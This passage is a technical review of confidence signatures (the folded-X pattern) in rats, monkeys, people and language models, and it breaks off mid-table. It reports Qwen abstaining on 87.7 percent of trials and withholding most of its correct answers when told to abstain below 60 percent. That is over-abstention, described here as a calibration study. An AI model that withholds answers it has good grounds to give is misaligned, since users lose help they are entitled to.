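Suppose the experimenter draws stimulus strengths evenly from a wide range in both directions. An observer who reads a value d then has no reason to think the true strength is above d rather than below it, and the noise determines how far away it might be. The chance that the true strength has the same sign as d is Φ(|d|). For a neutral stimulus, d is only noise. Φ converts a draw from the noise into its percentile, and percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Using |d| instead of d maps the lower half of that range onto the upper half, so confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Hangya and colleagues get the same average with an integral that works for any noise distribution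 symmetric around zero.

A well-calibrated observer can average 75 percent confidence on coin-flip decisions because the observer can't tell that the stimulus was neutral. Many of the trials that feel like 75 percent come from stimuli with real evidence in them, and the observer is right on 75 percent of all trials with that level of confidence. The observer looks overconfident only because the experimenter sorts the trials by a variable that the observer never sees. Hangya and colleagues suggest that some reports of people being overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones need to be reinterpreted for this reason.

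The average confidence of 0.75 at zero evidence depends on which stimulus strengths the experiment uses. If the only strengths are 0 and 1, equally common, the ideal observer's average confidence at 0 is about 0.64, because without strong stimuli even a large d justifies less confidence. In simulations of four million trials each, Rausch and Zehetleitner found that the average approached 0.75 only when strengths were spread evenly and finely over a range that included easy stimuli. Most studies that relied on the folded-X pattern used a handful of fixed strengths, so a neural signal that misses 0.75 at zero evidence may still represent confidence. For every distribution of strengths in the simulations, confidence rose with strength on correct trials and fell on errors, provided that the observer had no other information about how strong the stimulus was.

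### Rats sorting odor mixtures

The 2008 rat study introduced in the first section made the folded-X pattern a practical tool. The rats smelled a mixture of two odors and chose one of two sides according to which odor dominated. The experimenters could set the stimulus strength by changing the proportions, because a more lopsided mixture lies farther from the boundary between the categories.

Many orbitofrontal neurons fired as models of confidence predicted. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* reviews such signals and notes that some neurons fired more when the rat should have been sure, and others when it should have been unsure. As the mixture becomes more lopsided, the second kind fires less on correct trials and more on errors, so its firing is highest after errors on lopsided mixtures.

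The neurons' firing differed between correct and wrong choices for the same odor mixture, and the difference grew as the mixtures became easier. The researchers considered whether the firing might simply reflect the reward that rats had learned to expect from each mixture. A rat could learn that lopsided mixtures usually lead to water and even ones often don't, but the resulting expectation would be the same whether it had just chosen correctly or not. Something that varied within the rat from trial to trial must therefore have contributed.

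In a second version of the task, with delayed rewards, the rats were more willing to wait when the model implied higher confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner, who criticize the folded-X test, accept that waiting in this task follows the pattern. The behavioral result matters because a neuron could fit an equation without the rat acting on anything like it. Agreement between the neural signal and the behavior doesn't prove that the neurons control the waiting.

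The experimenters concluded that confidence needs only simple operations and may be a basic part of every decision. They meant this partly to correct the view that confidence requires metacognition or conscious awareness. Using the orbitofrontal signal as a standard for metacognition in machines therefore assumes more about the signal than its discoverers claimed.

### When the observer can tell how strong the stimulus is

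The observer in the derivation can infer the stimulus strength m on a given trial only from d. If the same observer were told m, confidence on errors would rise with m instead of falling.

With m known, the observer can compare how likely the reading d would be if the positive answer were correct, which puts the bell curve at m, and if the negative answer were, which puts it at −m. The log of the ratio between these two likelihoods is

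½(d + m)² − ½(d − m)² = 2md

and the log odds in favor of whichever answer the observer chose are 2m|d|. The size of d now counts for more when the observer knows that the stimulus is strong. On errors, |d| still shrinks as m grows, but the factor 2m grows faster than |d| shrinks. At strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, the mean log odds on error trials are about 0.64, 1.05 and 1.49. A log odds of 0.64 corresponds to 65 percent confidence and one of 1.49 to 82 percent. On correct trials the means are about 1.01, 2.58 and 8.22. Confidence rises on both kinds of trial, which is the double-increase pattern, and this observer makes no mistake in the calculation.

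An example adapted from Rausch and Zehetleitner shows why. A driver who misreads a traffic light in heavy rain knows that the view is poor and discounts the color they seem to see. A driver who misreads it on a clear day has good reason to trust the same impression, and so is more confident in the mistake.

Their general model covers the cases between full knowledge of the strength and none. The observer receives d and also a separate cue s, which depends on the stimulus strength but not on which answer is correct:

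P(right | d, s) = Σₖ P(mₖ) p(d | right, mₖ) p(s | mₖ) / Σⱼ Σₖ P(mₖ) p(d | j, mₖ) p(s | mₖ)

Here mₖ is one of the possible strengths and j runs over right and left, which are equally common. If s is uninformative, p(s | mₖ) is the same for every strength and cancels out, giving the observer in the original derivation. If s reveals the strength exactly, only one term remains in each sum over k and the log odds are 2m|d| again. In the simulations, a precise cue produced the double increase. As the cue became noisier, the slope on errors gradually changed from positive to negative, producing the folded-X when the cue was very noisy.

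Kiani and Shadlen's formula for the monkeys has the same structure, with elapsed time in place of s. Other cues, such as the sharpness, texture or duration of an image, can show more directly that viewing conditions were good, even if they don't favor either answer.

Some researchers had treated the double increase as a sign that people use a mental shortcut, mistaking a vivid stimulus for good evidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner tested this by measuring how well confidence predicted accuracy with and without the cue. An accurate cue improved the predictions, and even a very noisy one never made them worse, because the observer gives an uninformative cue no weight. A double increase is therefore compatible with perfect use of the evidence, although it doesn't show that a given animal achieves this.

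### How much of the signature survives

Adler and Ma had already raised two other objections in 2018. As Rausch and Zehetleitner summarize them, confidence averages 0.75 for neutral stimuli only if the range of stimuli is wide compared with the noise, and confidence on errors need not fall when the stimulus is only probabilistically related to the correct answer. Medical diagnosis illustrates the second objection. If a patient has typical flu symptoms but a different illness, a doctor will confidently misdiagnose flu, and the more typical the symptoms are, the more confident the doctor will be. The doctor perceived the symptoms correctly, so the error comes from the imperfect link between symptoms and illness rather than from noise in d.

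In a companion study, *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma also argue that experimenters must vary the stimulus's reliability, as well as its value, to test whether observers account for their own sensory uncertainty from trial to trial. The folded-X pattern usually appears in tasks that vary only the value. By this argument, the best-known demonstrations of the pattern in people could not establish that people compute a Bayesian probability.

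Hangya and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism in their proof. They write that the theorem fails if observers use knowledge of the stimulus strength to update their confidence, for example when all the hard trials come in one block and all the easy ones in another. Confidence on errors then can't fall as the stimulus gets stronger, because it starts at the lowest possible value, 50 percent. Their remedy is to mix the difficulties at random. This protects the mathematics, but it only removes knowledge that comes from the order of the trials. Observers can still tell how strong the stimulus is when the dots on the screen visibly move together or the picture is visibly faint.

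The published experiments roughly fit this prediction. In Rausch and Zehetleitner's review, the folded-X pattern appeared in three tasks where experimenters changed the balance of evidence between the two answers. People judged which ear had received faster clicks, which of two countries had more inhabitants, or which of two textures had unequal amounts of black and white. Confidence on errors rose in two studies of moving dots and one of briefly shown, masked patterns, where experimenters changed how visible the relevant feature was. Two further studies found it roughly flat, and in another the participants split between the two patterns.

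These studies differed in many other ways. In the ones that found a double increase, subjects more often reported their choice and their confidence at the same moment, as when monkeys chose and bet with a single eye movement. The masked-pattern study suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation, because confidence on errors rose whether people gave their rating with the choice or afterwards.

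### Two ways to make the same judgment easier

Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, varied both kinds of difficulty in the same people and on the same trials. In the first experiment, 57 people saw a striped patch for a tenth of a second, judged whether it tilted to the left or right of a 45-degree line, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The patch had one of three contrasts, which changed its reliability, or how clearly people could perceive the tilt. It also had one of three tilts, which changed its distance from the category boundary. These were half, one and two times each person's threshold, which averaged 2.26 degrees. Each person completed 900 trials. In the second experiment, 21 people judged the direction of moving dots, and the researchers varied the proportion of dots moving together instead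 of contrast. They excluded six of the 78 people across both experiments for performing near chance.

The two manipulations affected errors differently. The figures here are the average change in confidence rating per step toward an easier stimulus.

| What became easier | Experiment | Change on correct trials | Change on error trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the boundary | Striped patches | +0.14 | −0.05 |
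| Distance from the boundary | Moving dots | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Reliability | Striped patches | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Reliability | Moving dots | +0.29 | +0.16 |

For the striped patches, all four changes were statistically significant. For the dots, the two changes on errors were in the expected direction but just missed significance (p = 0.057 and 0.077), perhaps because only 17 people remained in the analysis. The double increase is therefore well supported for the patches and likely for the dots, though the fall on errors is small even for the patches.

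This design weakens the timing explanation considerably. If evidence arriving after the choice were the only cause of the folded-X pattern, sorting the same trials in two ways could not produce two different patterns. Late evidence might still strengthen the pattern in tasks that keep showing the stimulus after the choice.

Decision time doesn't explain the results for striped patches either. People took longer over their errors at high contrast than at low contrast, which should have made them less confident, yet their confidence rose. In other tasks, time does seem to contribute. In *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024) found that a model combining evidence with visibility reproduced the rise in confidence on both correct trials and errors, but made the rise on errors too shallow. A version that also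 used decision time came closer to the data.

An exception gives the visibility account some support. In an earlier experiment, Shekhar and Rahnev varied contrast and found a folded-X pattern, contrary to the general rule. The patches were embedded in visual noise so that the overall contrast of the image stayed constant, and people therefore probably couldn't see at a glance how good the stimulus was. However, when Xue and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people received explicit information about difficulty, the folded-X pattern disappeared but no clear double increase replaced it. Being told that a trial is easy may affect confidence less than seeing a sharp image.

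People were also more accurate but less confident with faint patches at a large tilt than with sharp patches at a small tilt. This may be irrational, but the participants could see the contrast directly and could only estimate the tilt, so the experimenters were again sorting trials partly by a variable hidden from them, as in the case of 0.75. Artificial networks that Xue and colleagues trained on the task showed a similar mismatch. Contrast affected their confidence more than their accuracy, and tilt did the reverse.

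Those networks differed from people on errors. Each of the 30 networks had four layers and a single output unit, and was trained on about 14,000 images of striped patches to classify their tilt. The sign of the output was the network's choice, and its absolute value counted as its confidence. Confidence on errors fell as tilt increased in all 30 networks, and as contrast increased in 29 of them. The networks showed a folded-X pattern for both manipulations, whereas people had shown it for only one.

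The result supports a weaker conclusion than Xue and colleagues' inference that human confidence involves metacognitive mechanisms that standard networks lack. A confidence score defined as the absolute value of the output is equivalent to |d|, so the folded-X pattern is roughly what we would expect from the derivation. The score included no separate information about contrast, and the networks were never trained to estimate their own accuracy. Adding a cue to contrast might be enough to produce the human pattern, and that cue would be a first-order signal because contrast is a property of the stimulus. Networks can also learn to output their uncertainty directly. Those in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025) did so for the location and pitch of sounds, and people's bets on individual trials closely tracked the networks' uncertainty.

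### A weak test of likeness to primates

Artificial systems easily produce a folded-X pattern. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar and colleagues (2025) tried seven rules for turning a network's outputs into a confidence score, and all seven produced the pattern. The 60 people they compared with the networks showed it too, though their average confidence on errors fell only from 2.74 to 2.68. Statistical tests also produce it. Hangya and colleagues simulated an experimenter who takes 20 measurements from each of two groups and guesses which group has the higher average. Across millions of simulated experiments, one minus the p-value of a t-test rose with the true difference between the groups when the guess was right and fell when it was wrong. They offer this as evidence of how general the pattern is, but it is also a reason not to treat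 the pattern as a mark of metacognition, since a t-test does not monitor itself.

A folded-X pattern in a language model would thus indicate that some quantity behaves like the distance of a noisy decision variable from zero. Question difficulty alone could not produce the pattern, but the pattern would not show whether the quantity is anything more than the decision variable.

Failing the test also means little, because people fail it when reliability varies, and so do monkeys that watch moving dots. Requiring a folded-X pattern from a model under every manipulation would hold it to a standard that primates don't meet, but a double increase alone could come from a crude measure of how easy the question looks. A closer comparison would vary distance from the boundary and reliability separately, and look for the folded-X when distance varies and the double increase when reliability varies.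 Finding both patterns would be evidence of a human-like use of cues but not of a separate evaluator, because the observer in Rausch and Zehetleitner's model produces both from two first-order signals.

Despite the dispute, confidence should still be higher on correct choices than on errors at the same stimulus strength. Observers show this gap whether or not they know the strength. The proof by Hangya and colleagues that confidence predicts accuracy beyond stimulus strength requires neither of the conditions behind the folded-X, only that accuracy depends on the decision variable from trial to trial. The t-test shows the gap too, so the gap doesn't prove metacognition, but a signal without it could hardly count as confidence in a particular choice.

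The human experiments can't show why the animal recordings differ. The clearest folded-X pattern came from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, in a task that varied the distance from a category boundary. The double increase came from the parietal cortex of monkeys, in a task that varied the reliability of motion. Because species, brain area and type of difficulty all differed, the contrast gives no good reason to think that orbitofrontal neurons compute a truer form of confidence than parietal ones. Recording from both areas in the same monkeys, while varying the tilt of a patch on some trials and its contrast on others, would separate these possible causes.

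## Whether language models show the same statistical pattern

The folded-X pattern is easier to look for in a language model than in an animal, because experimenters can read the candidate decision variable exactly. This variable is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues used four models that accept both images and text to test whether this difference varies as a noisy decision variable should. Three of them, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 (12 billion each), are small open models that answered with a single letter or word. The fourth, Google's Gemini Flash 3, reasons in writing before it answers. Once such a model has written out its answer, the logits no longer vary usefully, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90 percent of its length and asked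 for the answer there. Accuracy at that point was about the same as after the full reasoning.

### Irrelevant details in place of noise

The main tasks were simple judgments about pictures. The models had to say which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. The experimenters controlled the stimulus strength exactly in each task, for instance by setting the difference in contrast between the patches.

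A monkey that sees the same dots twice can end up with two different values of d because its neurons are noisy. These models compute the same logits every time they receive the same image, so the noise term ε in d = Δ + ε is zero. To replace neural noise with variation across images, Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each stimulus strength that differed only in irrelevant details. They redrew the grain of the noise patches, shifted the circles by up to six pixels, and varied the size of the single shape by up to 6 percent. Such details push the logits slightly toward the right answer in some images and away from it in others. Experimenters also redraw the dots at a given motion strength in the moving-dots task, which adds to the variation from the monkey's neurons.

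This substitution weakens one of the study's conclusions. The researchers wanted to know whether the logit difference is a true decision variable or a rough preference score that irrelevant features can sway. But in their images, irrelevant features supply the noise. A score that equals the true stimulus strength plus an unrelated effect of irrelevant features has the same mathematical form as d = Δ + ε, so it will show the same patterns. The tests can rule out a score that irrelevant features distort systematically, but not one that they shift at random.

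### Four signatures, from the weakest to the strictest

In the first signature, the model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows. In the second, the logit difference rises steadily with the evidence, from clearly negative to clearly positive. A crude preference score could produce both patterns, so they show little more than that the model can detect the stimulus.

The third signature, which is more demanding, is that among images of equal stimulus strength, answers with a larger logit difference should be right more often. On the contrast task, stimulus strength alone predicted whether Qwen would be right with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the size of the logit difference and 0.926 for the two together. Answers with a larger logit difference were also right more often within separate ranges of stimulus strength, in every model and task the researchers analyzed.

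The folded-X is the fourth and strictest signature. For Qwen on the contrast task, the size of the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of contrast difference on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors. The contrast difference never exceeded about 0.4, so a straight line with these slopes would rise by about 3.2 logits on correct trials and fall by about 0.4 on errors. The theory predicts that the fall on errors will be much shallower than the rise on correct trials. The table gives the slopes for some of the other combinations of model and task. Only their signs can be compared between rows, because the models' logits and the tasks' units differ.

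| Model | Task | Slope on correct trials | Slope on error trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 | Contrast | +48.74 | flat |
| Gemma 3 | Shape | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 4 | Contrast | +58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemma 4 | Shape | +150.94 | −34.55 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | +13.84 | −19.10 |

Gemma 3 on the contrast task is the one exception to the pattern. Kumaran and colleagues call its flat error line neutral, which is a little generous because the theory predicts a fall and the analysis used more than 50,000 images. But a few gross misjudgments of easy images could flatten the line, as careless slips did in the bell-curve example, so the exception doesn't refute the theory. The researchers left out Gemma 4 on the size task because it was right only 50.9 percent of the time.

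A constant preference for one answer could also produce the folded-X, even without noise. When the circles were equal, Qwen chose the lower one as larger only about 12.5 percent of the time. The lower circle's radius had to be nearly 6 percent larger before Qwen chose it half the time. If this bias were perfectly steady, Qwen would wrongly choose the upper circle by a margin equivalent to a 4 percent difference in radius when the lower circle was 2 percent larger, and by a margin of only 1 percent when it was 5 percent larger. The logit difference on errors would therefore shrink as the stimulus got stronger, which is the falling half of the folded-X.

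The size task is therefore weak evidence. Qwen's contrast result is stronger, because its bias was only about a fifth of the range of contrasts over which its choices went from 25 to 75 percent. In the shape task, the experimenters removed most of the bias by placing the boundary between angular and round where each model was undecided, and all three open models still showed the folded-X. This means that a "correct" answer in that task is one that agrees with the model's own usual judgment. On a scale from 0 for a square to 1 for a circle, the boundary was at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3, so the two models would disagree about many shapes and both count as correct.

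### Comparing cities from memory

The fourth task used no images. Qwen judged which of two cities has the larger population, in 50,000 comparisons drawn from 5,000 large cities. The stimulus strength was the ratio between the two populations. Qwen was right only 61.8 percent of the time and favored whichever city came first, but the folded-X still appeared. For each doubling of the ratio, the size of the logit difference rose by 0.304 on correct trials and fell by 0.145 on errors. Gemma 3 answered 100,000 questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and showed the pattern more sharply (+0.678 and −0.589) at a similar accuracy. Adding the exact population ratio to the analysis for Gemma 3 left the link between logit difference and correctness almost unchanged, so variation in difficulty within each range of ratios can't explain that link.

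A model that chose the more famous city would probably produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that the models recalled and compared populations. Fame increases with population but also varies for other reasons, so a difference in fame would behave like the population ratio plus noise. Kumaran and colleagues count a city's prominence among the sources of variation in this task.

Qwen's logit difference looks like a poor predictor of errors here, with an AUROC of only 0.590, but the score is low mostly because of the task. If one variable with normally distributed noise produces 61.8 percent correct answers at a single level of difficulty, ranking the answers by the size of that variable gives an AUROC of about 0.60 at best. Mixing difficulties raises this maximum somewhat, but Qwen's score isn't far below it.

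Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that AUROC depends on both the quality of a confidence signal and the difficulty of the task. They prefer a ratio that compares the information in a system's confidence ratings with the information available from its answers. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium to make two-choice judgments about sentences and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and found ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90. The two measures can rank signals differently. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but DeepSeek's ratio was lower.

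### Blurred scenes

The folded-X disappeared when the questions became more complex. The experimenters showed Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 computer-drawn scenes of colored objects and asked whether two groups were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present. They made the questions harder by blurring the scenes.

The models also showed the third signature, since adding the logit difference to the amount of blur raised the AUROC for predicting correctness by between 0.029 and 0.072. The logit difference still helped after controlling for the number of objects, their colors and how crowded they were, although one analysis of Gemini's counting didn't produce a usable estimate. On correct trials, the logit difference grew as the scenes got sharper. On errors, it did not clearly fall in any of the four combinations of model and task. It stayed roughly flat in three and rose slightly in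 the fourth, Qwen's counting.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that this result neither supports nor contradicts the theory. The theory predicts the folded-X for decisions in which the experimenter knows what counts as evidence for each answer and how that evidence becomes the decision variable. A difference in contrast favors left or right, but blur only removes information, and nobody knows how it affects the model's decision variable. The missing folded-X doesn't show whether the model is using information that the experimenters consider irrelevant, ignoring information they consider relevant, or combining the right information badly.

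This account fairly describes what the data can support, but it leaves the strictest signature untestable on such questions. If a folded-X would support the theory but its absence isn't evidence either way, no result could count against the theory. The third signature is still testable, because the logit difference could have added nothing to blur. To make the fourth testable, someone would have to specify in advance how blur affects the decision.

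Rausch and Zehetleitner's model could explain why the blurred scenes fit the theory. Blur reduces reliability, and if a language model can detect how blurred an image is, its error line should be flat or rising. If this explanation is right, language models that register blur more precisely should have error lines that rise more. Researchers could test this by training a probe to read the amount of blur from each model's activations, though the model might not use everything the probe finds.

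They could also vary both kinds of difficulty in one task, as in the experiments with striped patches. For instance, they could ask whether a scene contains more cubes or more spheres, and change the difference in number and the blur separately. So far, the evidence that the two kinds of difficulty affect a language model's errors differently comes from different tasks. The evidence from Qwen is also limited because the researchers analyzed only questions whose answer was yes, to avoid the model's strong tendency to say yes. All of its correct answers were therefore "yes" and all of its errors were "no", so some of the difference between its correct and error lines could come from the difference between the two words.

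### A signal that also picks the answer

In the tasks where models pass, the logit difference resembles the running total in monkey LIP and has the same limitation, which is that its size can't indicate that the answer its sign selects is wrong. This first-order quantity alone can produce the folded-X, so passing all four tests doesn't show whether a model also evaluates its answers in some second-order way. Kumaran and colleagues don't claim that it does, but they leave open the possibility that a separate evaluation underlies the confidence models state in words.

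In the one direct comparison with people, a language model's stated confidence didn't clearly show the pattern. Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, asked 87 people 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan and asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the same questions 87 times. GPT-4 was right more often than the people, but its average confidence stayed between 93 and 97 percent in every question format. On four-option questions, it was slightly more confident when wrong (99 percent) than when right (96 percent), while people averaged 51 percent when wrong and 77 percent when right.

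GPT-4's confidence in correct answers and in errors separated only weakly and inconsistently as questions got easier. The people didn't produce a clean folded-X either, since their confidence on errors rose for the easiest quarter of the questions. This test is much cruder than the one with images because it had only 20 questions in each format and measured how easy a question was by how often people or GPT-4 got it right. Yoshizawa and colleagues also measured only GPT-4's text output, so its logits could still have shown the pattern.

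### Good ranking and a badly placed threshold

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Qwen's later behavior follows the logit difference. After Qwen judged the contrast of two patches, the researchers showed it the image again, along with its answer, and let it either pass the answer on to the user or abstain. The prompt told it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60 percent chance of being correct, even though abstaining would disappoint the user.

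Qwen withheld its answer on 87.7 percent of trials. The answers it submitted were right 99.95 percent of the time, compared with 92.2 percent for all its answers. But the answers it withheld were right 91.2 percent of the time, so it withheld about 800 correct answers in every 1,000 trials.

The model chose well which answers to withhold. The logit difference from the first stage predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.796 for stimulus strength, and it still predicted abstention among images of similar stimulus strength. This relationship is a reasonable counterpart to the intermediate firing in LIP before a monkey takes the sure bet.

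Kumaran and colleagues call the policy nearly optimal because it agreed on 91.6 percent of trials with a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences. But if the rule abstains as often as Qwen did, the two would agree on about 78 percent of trials by chance, because both would abstain on most of them. On the same assumption, about a third of the answers Qwen gave were ones the rule would have withheld.

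The threshold was far off. With two options, an observer who followed the instruction and judged its chances accurately would withhold only answers with a 50 to 60 percent chance of being right. Confidence can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. In an example from Servajean and Servajean, someone who reports 100 percent confidence in every correct answer and 99 percent in every wrong one ranks the answers perfectly but is hugely overconfident about the errors. Qwen made the opposite mistake and acted as if it were far less reliable than it was. The information needed to avoid this must have been in the first-stage logits, because after a single change of scale they matched Qwen's accuracy well on new trials.

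The 60 percent threshold in the instructions hardly seems to have worked as a probability. Kumaran and colleagues chose it by trial and error, because more permissive prompts made Qwen give nearly every answer and stricter ones made it withhold nearly every answer. They wanted enough of both responses to study the ranking and were not trying to test the threshold.

Their other study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, shows how much a model's threshold for abstaining depends on the prompt's wording. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. With one wording, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the stated level reached 80 percent. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80 percent when the stated level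 was 100 percent. GPT-4o, given a cautious prompt without a number, behaved as if its threshold were about 77 percent.

Models tend to move the threshold in the right direction. When Servajean and Servajean warned three models that one of two answers was risky, the models generally needed more evidence before giving that answer. A model can therefore adjust appropriately to the stakes and still misplace a threshold stated as a number.

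### A probability or the strength of the evidence

Kumaran and colleagues point out that their tests cannot distinguish between two interpretations of the logit difference. It might represent the probability that the answer is correct, or it might represent only the strength of the evidence, without accounting for its reliability. At any one level of reliability, stronger evidence always means a higher probability of being correct, so both interpretations rank the answers identically and predict the same four signatures.

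Confidence based on the probability of being right diverges from confidence based on the strength of the evidence alone when the reliability of the evidence changes. *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) gives an example with three levels of difficulty. The same internal reading, one unit from the decision boundary, implies odds of being right of 1.6 to 1 (about 62 percent) in the hardest condition, 2.7 to 1 (about 73 percent) in the middle one and 7.4 to 1 (about 88 percent) in the easiest. Someone who reports high confidence above a fixed probability therefore needs a stronger reading when the condition is harder, while someone who relies on the evidence alone uses the same cutoff in every condition.

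Xue and colleagues looked for this difference in three experiments, each with 20 people who judged the tilt of striped patches at three contrasts. In the second experiment, a cue announced the difficulty before each trial. In the third, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time, and people received feedback. In all three, people's cutoffs were much more stable when measured in evidence than in probability. Models based on raw evidence also fitted better than matching models based on probability, whichever further assumptions the researchers tried. With practice, though, the cutoffs shifted somewhat toward a fixed probability.

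Xue and colleagues suggest that in an artificial network, the output of the last layer would count as raw evidence, while a version converted into log odds would not. This rule is hard to apply to a language model because its logits are the output of the last layer, but the difference between two logits also equals the log of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the two answers. Whether those log odds match the real odds of being right has to be tested, and the answer may vary between models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured confidence from token probabilities in four models on two sets of questions. The confidence signal was more variable for correct answers than for wrong ones in two of the models, less variable in a third and about equally variable in the fourth. A single formula for converting such scores into probabilities is therefore unlikely to suit all four.

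One addition to the contrast task would separate the two possibilities. Experimenters would vary the difference between the patches as before and, independently, degrade both patches by several fixed amounts. They would then compare answers that have the same logit difference but come from different degradation levels. If the logit difference represents a probability, those answers should be equally accurate at every level. If it represents raw evidence, they should be less accurate when the patches are more degraded.

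A model may not detect the degradation, and then even a genuine estimate of probability couldn't account for it. The experimenters could state the level of degradation in the prompt on half the trials, much as Xue and colleagues told their participants the difficulty. If accuracy at a given logit difference still fell with degradation on those trials, the model would be relying on raw evidence, as Xue's participants mostly did.

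## Whether any brain area evaluates decisions separately from making them

Neither a language model's logit difference nor the running total in LIP can indicate that the choice it has just produced is probably wrong, and the recordings of Zylberberg and Shadlen do not show LIP neurons signaling that a choice was wrong. People, however, often know at once when they have pressed the wrong button in a simple laboratory task, and electrodes on the scalp detect a distinctive voltage change at about the moment of the mistake. If monkeys have a signal that can indicate that a choice was wrong, it would set a higher standard for language models than LIP does.

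### An evaluator with its own evidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose that a brain can evaluate its own choice much as one person evaluates another's. Suppose two people watch the same moving dots. One says which way the dots are going, and the other judges whether that answer was right. Their impressions usually agree because they saw the same dots, but sometimes differ because each person's impression has its own noise. In the model, one brain holds both impressions and uses one to make the choice and the other to evaluate it.

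Let w be the correct answer, −1 for left and +1 for right. The decision variable is d = w + ε₁, and its sign determines the choice. The evaluator has a variable of its own, e = w + ε₂, and the two noise terms are correlated. The evaluator cannot read d. It has e, the choice, and a rough idea of how noisy and how correlated the two variables are, from which it computes

P(w | e, choice) ∝ P(w | e) × P(choice | e, w)

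The first factor is the probability that w is the correct answer, given e alone. The second is the probability of this choice, given e, if w is the correct answer. Confidence is the resulting probability that the choice matches w.

One of Fleming and Daw's simulations gives both noise terms a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the system chooses left but e is +1.5, fairly strong evidence for right. Based on e alone, left has about a 5 percent chance of being correct. But the choice is also evidence, because it depends on d, which the evaluator can't see. With e at +1.5, the system would choose left 27 percent of the time if left were correct, and only 5 percent if right were. Including this evidence raises the chance that left is correct from 5 to 20 percent. The system still rates right as four times as likely as the left it chose, so it has detected an error.

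| Evaluator's reading e | Chance that left is correct, from e alone | Confidence after choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| −1.5 | 95% | 96% |

In the middle row, e favors neither answer, and confidence is still 69 percent because the system's choices are usually right.

With these settings, 16 percent of choices are wrong. Confidence falls below 50 percent on about 30 percent of those errors and about 3 percent of correct choices. As the correlation between d and e rises, the model detects fewer errors, because e contains more of the same error that produced the wrong choice. When the correlation reaches 1 and the noise is equal, e equals d, and confidence cannot fall below 50 percent.

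A brain that detects its own errors does not necessarily evaluate decisions separately from making them. Fleming and Daw also simulate a simpler model in which e is d plus evidence that arrives after the choice, and that model detects errors too. Both models produce the folded-X pattern, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

The models differ on whether making a choice should affect confidence. If e already contains all the information in d, the choice adds no information. If e and d are partly independent, people learn something from their own choice, so confidence rated after choosing should separate right from wrong answers better than confidence rated before, and should be lower on average. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Ratings given after the decision separated right from wrong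 answers better. Confidence was also lower, but not significantly. The result supports the model in which e and d are partly independent, but Fleming and Daw acknowledge another possible explanation. The evidence may fade before the rating, leaving the choice as the best remaining record of it.

The model doesn't specify where in the brain e would be. It might be in other neurons, in the same neurons a moment later, or in a noisy copy of d that another area receives. A noisy copy of d would give that area a separate signal, but the signal alone could never justify reversing the choice. The choice reveals which side of zero d was on, and every value on that side favors the chosen answer. To detect an error, an area needs some information about the correct answer that the choice did not use, so finding separate neurons for confidence is not enough to show that an area can detect errors.

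### Neurons that link a choice to a later bet

In *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*, Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012) looked for neurons that connect a choice with a bet on it. They recorded from three frontal areas in two monkeys: the frontal eye field and the supplementary eye field, which help control eye movements, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which studies of people had linked to metacognition.

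A dim target appeared in one of four places, and between 17 and 67 milliseconds later identical white squares covered all four. After a delay, the monkey looked at the place where it thought the target had been, and received no feedback. Once it had looked at a new central spot, two colored targets appeared, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. A high bet earned five drops of water after a correct choice, but no water and a five-second timeout after a wrong one. A low bet earned three drops after a correct choice and two after a wrong one.

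The high and low targets swapped places at random, so the monkey could not plan its betting movement until they appeared. This removes the doubt about eye-movement planning that affects the LIP betting experiment.

Both monkeys bet high more often after correct choices, even among trials with the same interval before the squares appeared. Soon after the target appeared, neurons in all three areas fired more on correct trials than on wrong ones. To isolate activity related to the evaluation, Middlebrooks and Sommer compared correct choices followed by high bets with correct choices followed by low bets. They focused on the 400 milliseconds around the moment the monkey's gaze returned to the center, after the choice and before the betting targets appeared.

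| Area | Neurons recorded | Neurons that fired differently before high and low bets | Average firing before high bets (spikes per second) | Average firing before low bets (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
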